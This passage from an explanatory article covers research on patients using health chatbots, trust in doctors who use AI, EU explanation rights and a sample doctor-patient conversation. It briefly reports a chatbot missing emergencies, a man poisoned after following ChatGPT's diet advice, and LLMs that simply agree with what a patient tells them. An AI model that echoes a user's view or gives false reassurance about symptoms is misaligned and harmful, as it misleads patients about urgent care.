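Other research has involved real users but doesn't repeat this comparison with a current model. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in China, but all of them used the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, another model from 2024. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offers both a questionnaire and an LLM-based chat. The session logs record what users said they would do next, but not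 what a doctor later found.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* that the product missed more than half of emergency cases, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The study tested the system's advice rather than what users do with it, but the result is a good reason not to take a calm answer as proof that it is safe to wait.

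### How to check a chatbot's answer

Reading an answer carefully is a weak check for someone without medical training. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude similarly high ratings, while five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and advice about urgency. Both groups were very small, but the result is consistent with the poor choices made by Bean's participants.

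Comparing the answer with an independent source is more useful, though few people seem to do it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 19 percent of the 63 cross-checked what they read, and about 48 percent followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites.

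A patient can also mislead a chatbot by telling it what she thinks is wrong. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had an LLM play patients who favored a wrong diagnosis and emphasized the symptoms that fit it. The accuracy of six older LLMs fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, dropped from 82.3 to 73.8 percent. Instructing the LLMs to watch for the patient's bias did not reliably help. These patients were simulated and unusually stubborn, so the drop may be a different size in real conversations.

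It therefore makes sense for patients to describe their symptoms, their timing, other illnesses and current medicines before mentioning any theory about the cause. Open questions are also safer than closed ones. "Could this be stress?" steers the chatbot towards stress, whereas "What could cause this, and which causes would be an emergency?" lets it raise causes the patient hasn't considered. None of these studies tested all of this advice together, but it takes little effort to follow.

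If a chatbot tells a patient to seek emergency care, she should go, since she may lose just an evening if the advice is wrong. She could die if it wrongly tells her to rest, so she should confirm reassuring advice with a nurse or doctor when her symptoms are severe, sudden or getting worse. If she has possible signs of a stroke or heart attack, she should call an ambulance before opening a chatbot.

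She should also save the conversation and show it to her doctor. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see what the chatbot had told him, which made the cause harder to reconstruct.

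### What makes patients trust a doctor who used AI

A patient whose doctor used AI often has to judge the decision by the doctor's account of how it was made. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts in two online experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany, reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. Each participant imagined being the patient in four eye appointments, such as an emergency visit for a detached retina.

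Some participants read about a doctor who used no AI. Others read about a doctor whose AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, or one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output together with the images or gave an independent assessment first. Participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

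| How the doctor worked | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlighted features, seen with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI highlighted features, seen after the doctor's assessment | Not tested | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's assessment | Not tested | 5.35 |

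In both experiments, trust was lowest when the AI suggested a diagnosis and the doctor saw it together with the images. When the doctor gave an assessment first, the suggested diagnosis no longer lowered trust significantly. Participants' comments help explain this, as many worried that doctors would rely too much on AI, and some wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis without being "primed by the AI's suggestion".

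Willingness to follow the advice changed less. It didn't differ significantly between groups in the first experiment, and in the second the averages ranged from 5.38 to 5.89. Every appointment ended with a worrying result that called for action, so people may have wanted to be cautious even when they doubted the process.

The participants' average age was about 25, and many were employees studying part-time. Older patients with glaucoma might respond differently, especially to a doctor they have known for years.

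### Why higher trust isn't better judgment

Schaffernak's experiments can't show whether patients judged the decisions well. The descriptions patients read didn't include what the AI had found or whether it agreed with the doctor. No group read about a wrong decision, so nobody could show good judgment by rejecting one.

Experiments with clinicians give only mixed support for the participants' preference for doctors who answer before consulting the AI. A patient who hears that her doctor did this learns something useful about the process, but she still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is right.

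People also judge a professional's skill by how AI is used in the work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients while they watched a technician scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician's expertise higher when AI monitored the scan automatically than when she asked the AI for help or worked without it. If she made an error, their opinion of her fell, even though she corrected it and the final scan was satisfactory. They were responding to real evidence about the technician, but they could not assess the quality of the scan itself.

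Researchers would have to include unsound decisions in a study to find out whether an explanation improves patients' judgment. Suppose 100 patients receive a sound decision and another 100 an unsound one, and 20 in each group ask for a second opinion. A reassuring leaflet about AI cuts this to 10 in each group. Trust has gone up, but patients are no better at telling the decisions apart. If a different leaflet lists the facts the system didn't have, 20 patients with a sound decision and 50 with an unsound one ask for a second opinion. This leaflet has helped patients judge the decisions, even if their average trust is lower.

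### Fear, pain and low health literacy

Participants in Bean's and Schaffernak's studies responded to imagined illnesses, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Much of what these studies suggest about frightened patients is therefore inferred from other situations.

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer found that anxiety makes people more willing to use advice, so anxious patients may follow more of a chatbot's advice, whether it is good or bad. Small changes in wording can change a chatbot's answer, so someone who keeps asking may eventually get the reassurance she wants. No study cited here has directly shown either effect in anxious patients using AI.

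Schaffernak and colleagues cite a study by Detjen and colleagues in which people trusted AI readings of mammograms less than doctors' readings but were still willing to follow an AI recommendation for a biopsy, presumably to be safe. A patient who has just received a frightening result may therefore agree to a procedure without asking about alternatives, even if she doubts the source of the recommendation. Her doctor should raise the alternatives even if she doesn't ask.

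She may also remember little of the explanation. Stress impaired the memory of paramedics in LeBlanc's study, though a professional treating a patient is in a very different position from someone hearing a diagnosis. If treatment can wait, the doctor can explain the decision first and go through the AI's part in a second conversation, with a relative present and a written summary to take home.

Pain probably makes it harder for patients to give a full account of their symptoms. In more than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, participants left out information at the start, even though they were sitting at a computer with the symptoms written out for them. A relative can help by checking what the patient has typed or told the doctor.

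The evidence on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, is more direct. Between 22 and 58 percent of EU citizens report difficulty with this, according to *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026). Even highly educated people often struggle with medical statistics. Adding technical detail can overload patients, who then defer to the doctor instead of thinking about the explanation. That finding comes from research on medical decisions in general, but there is little reason to expect AI to be easier to understand. Plain language isn't enough either, since the lay people in Xu's experiment followed an LLM's readable explanations whether they were right or wrong.

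Short lessons may help people use a chatbot. In the trial by Li and colleagues, about half of the participants first had access to videos of 30 seconds or less on tasks such as starting a conversation and steering it. Evaluators then rated how well participants showed awareness of their own health needs in their conversations. The average rating was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without them. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people, but smaller in rural areas than in cities. The trial didn't test whether the lessons helped anyone notice wrong advice.

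### What a patient can ask for

A patient doesn't need to understand how a model works to ask useful questions about its part in her care.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Did you use AI, and for what? | The specific task, and whether the clinician made an assessment first |
| What did it know about me? | The scan, tests or notes it used, and anything important it lacked |
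| How often is it wrong for people like me? | A number out of 100, or an admission that nobody has measured it |
| What else could we do, and what if we wait? | The main alternatives, with their risks |
| Who else can look at this? | A named person or service, and how long it will take |

The first answer may somewhat reduce the patient's trust in the doctor. HealthDay's *Survey reveals public has negative perceptions of physicians using AI* covers an experiment in which people rated physicians as less trustworthy if a description mentioned that they used AI, even for administration. The average rating fell from 3.88 points to between 3.61 and 3.66. AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* reports that the researchers advise doctors to address patients' concerns and point out the benefits. That may restore trust, but patients also need to hear about AI's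 limits to judge the decision.

A passing mention of AI may not be enough for patients to understand how it was used. In Schaffernak's second experiment, 189 of 850 respondents couldn't correctly say what the AI had done or when the doctor had looked at it, so the researchers excluded them. The descriptions were deliberately subtle, but respondents were reading at their own pace and had no diagnosis to worry about.

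The second question draws on the patient's knowledge of her own medical history. She can notice that her record lists a drug she stopped taking last year or omits an operation, even if she can't tell whether software has misread her scan. The doctor can then correct the record and consider whether the recommendation still applies.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. The second clinician should look at the original scan and form a view before seeing the AI's output or the first doctor's conclusion. If the second hospital uses the same software, getting the same result again adds almost no evidence that the result is correct.

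Some patients use a chatbot to help them judge medical decisions. In interviews reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a participant with stomach pain suspected a virus, but the AI and the doctor both pointed to recent eating habits. The participant then trusted the doctor more. The agreement was some evidence for the doctor's explanation because it contradicted what the participant believed. It would have been much weaker evidence if the participant had first told the chatbot the doctor's diagnosis, since an LLM may just agree with what it is told.

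MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* describes research in which disagreement between a doctor and an AI system made people more uncertain, especially those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. A doctor who disagrees with the system should therefore say what evidence led her to a different conclusion, such as an examination finding that it didn't have.

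A patient who contests a decision wants someone to change it, which goes further than asking for another opinion. Suppose a hospital turns down a woman for rehabilitation after software rates her chance of recovery as low. Her record says she lives in a nursing home, but she moved back to her own apartment in the spring. If a reviewer reruns the software on the same record, it will give the same rating. The hospital should correct the record and have the case reviewed by a clinician who can overturn the decision. It should also tell the woman how long the review will take and what care she will get in the meantime.

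### When the law gives patients a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't cover most AI medical devices. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, whereas medical devices usually count as high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products. Ankolekar describes the duty to explain more broadly, as applying to high-risk systems in general, which would include many devices.

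Annex III includes some medical uses, such as systems that triage emergency patients or rank emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services. If a hospital relied on a listed triage system when it made a patient wait, the patient might be able to use Article 86. A woman whose radiologist used AI to read her mammogram generally couldn't, unless the system also had a listed use.

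Even for a listed system, the right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a different decision. The EU has also postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, so the right may be hard to use until they apply.

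Another route is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and its safeguards include giving people meaningful information about the logic involved. But a clinician usually makes the final decision, so most medical AI falls outside Article 22. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. The claim is weaker even if the clinician accepted the system's output without checking it.

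A hospital can promise more than these laws require. It could answer the questions in the table for any patient whose diagnosis or treatment AI influenced, and offer a review by a clinician who wasn't involved. A 2026 study reported by epocrates calls for research on how to communicate AI processes and safeguards to patients, so a hospital should test its wording before printing leaflets.

### A conversation about a spot on the lung

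Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation should cover the recommendation, the system's confidence in practical terms, its main limits and the alternatives. The following conversation, with an invented patient and figures, shows how a doctor might do this in a few minutes.

Elena is 61 and has had a CT scan for a cough. Her doctor begins with the result. "The scan shows a spot on your right lung, about nine millimeters across. Most spots like this aren't cancer, but some are, and we can't tell which from one scan. I recommend another scan in three months to see whether it grows." She then stops and asks what worries Elena most.

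Elena wants to know whether a computer found it. "A radiologist found it first," the doctor says. "She thought it was probably a scar. Then she saw that the AI software had marked it as suspicious. A second radiologist looked at the scan without seeing either opinion, and he wasn't sure. That's why I don't want to ignore the spot."

When Elena asks how often the software is right, the doctor answers from the hospital's own records instead of the percentage on the screen. "We looked back at 200 patients with spots that the software had marked. Twenty had cancer and 180 didn't. That gives us a rough idea, but your own chance could be higher or lower. The software analyzed only the scan, so it didn't account for your past smoking, which raises the risk, or your pneumonia last winter, which can leave a scar."

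Elena asks whether she could have the spot removed now. The doctor explains that a biopsy could give an answer sooner but might cause bleeding or a collapsed lung, and that a different type of scan is also possible. "If waiting three months would be too hard for you, we can talk about those. You can also ask a specialist at another hospital to look at the scan. I'd send the images without the software's result, so they can make up their own mind."

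Before Elena leaves, the doctor asks her to explain the plan in her own words. "The computer thinks I have cancer, but you want to wait," Elena says. The doctor tries again. "The computer marked the spot as one to check. It can't tell whether you have cancer, and neither can I yet. The next scan will help us find out." The doctor writes down the date of the scan, the symptoms Elena should come back sooner for, and a number to call. She also arranges to phone Elena the next day.
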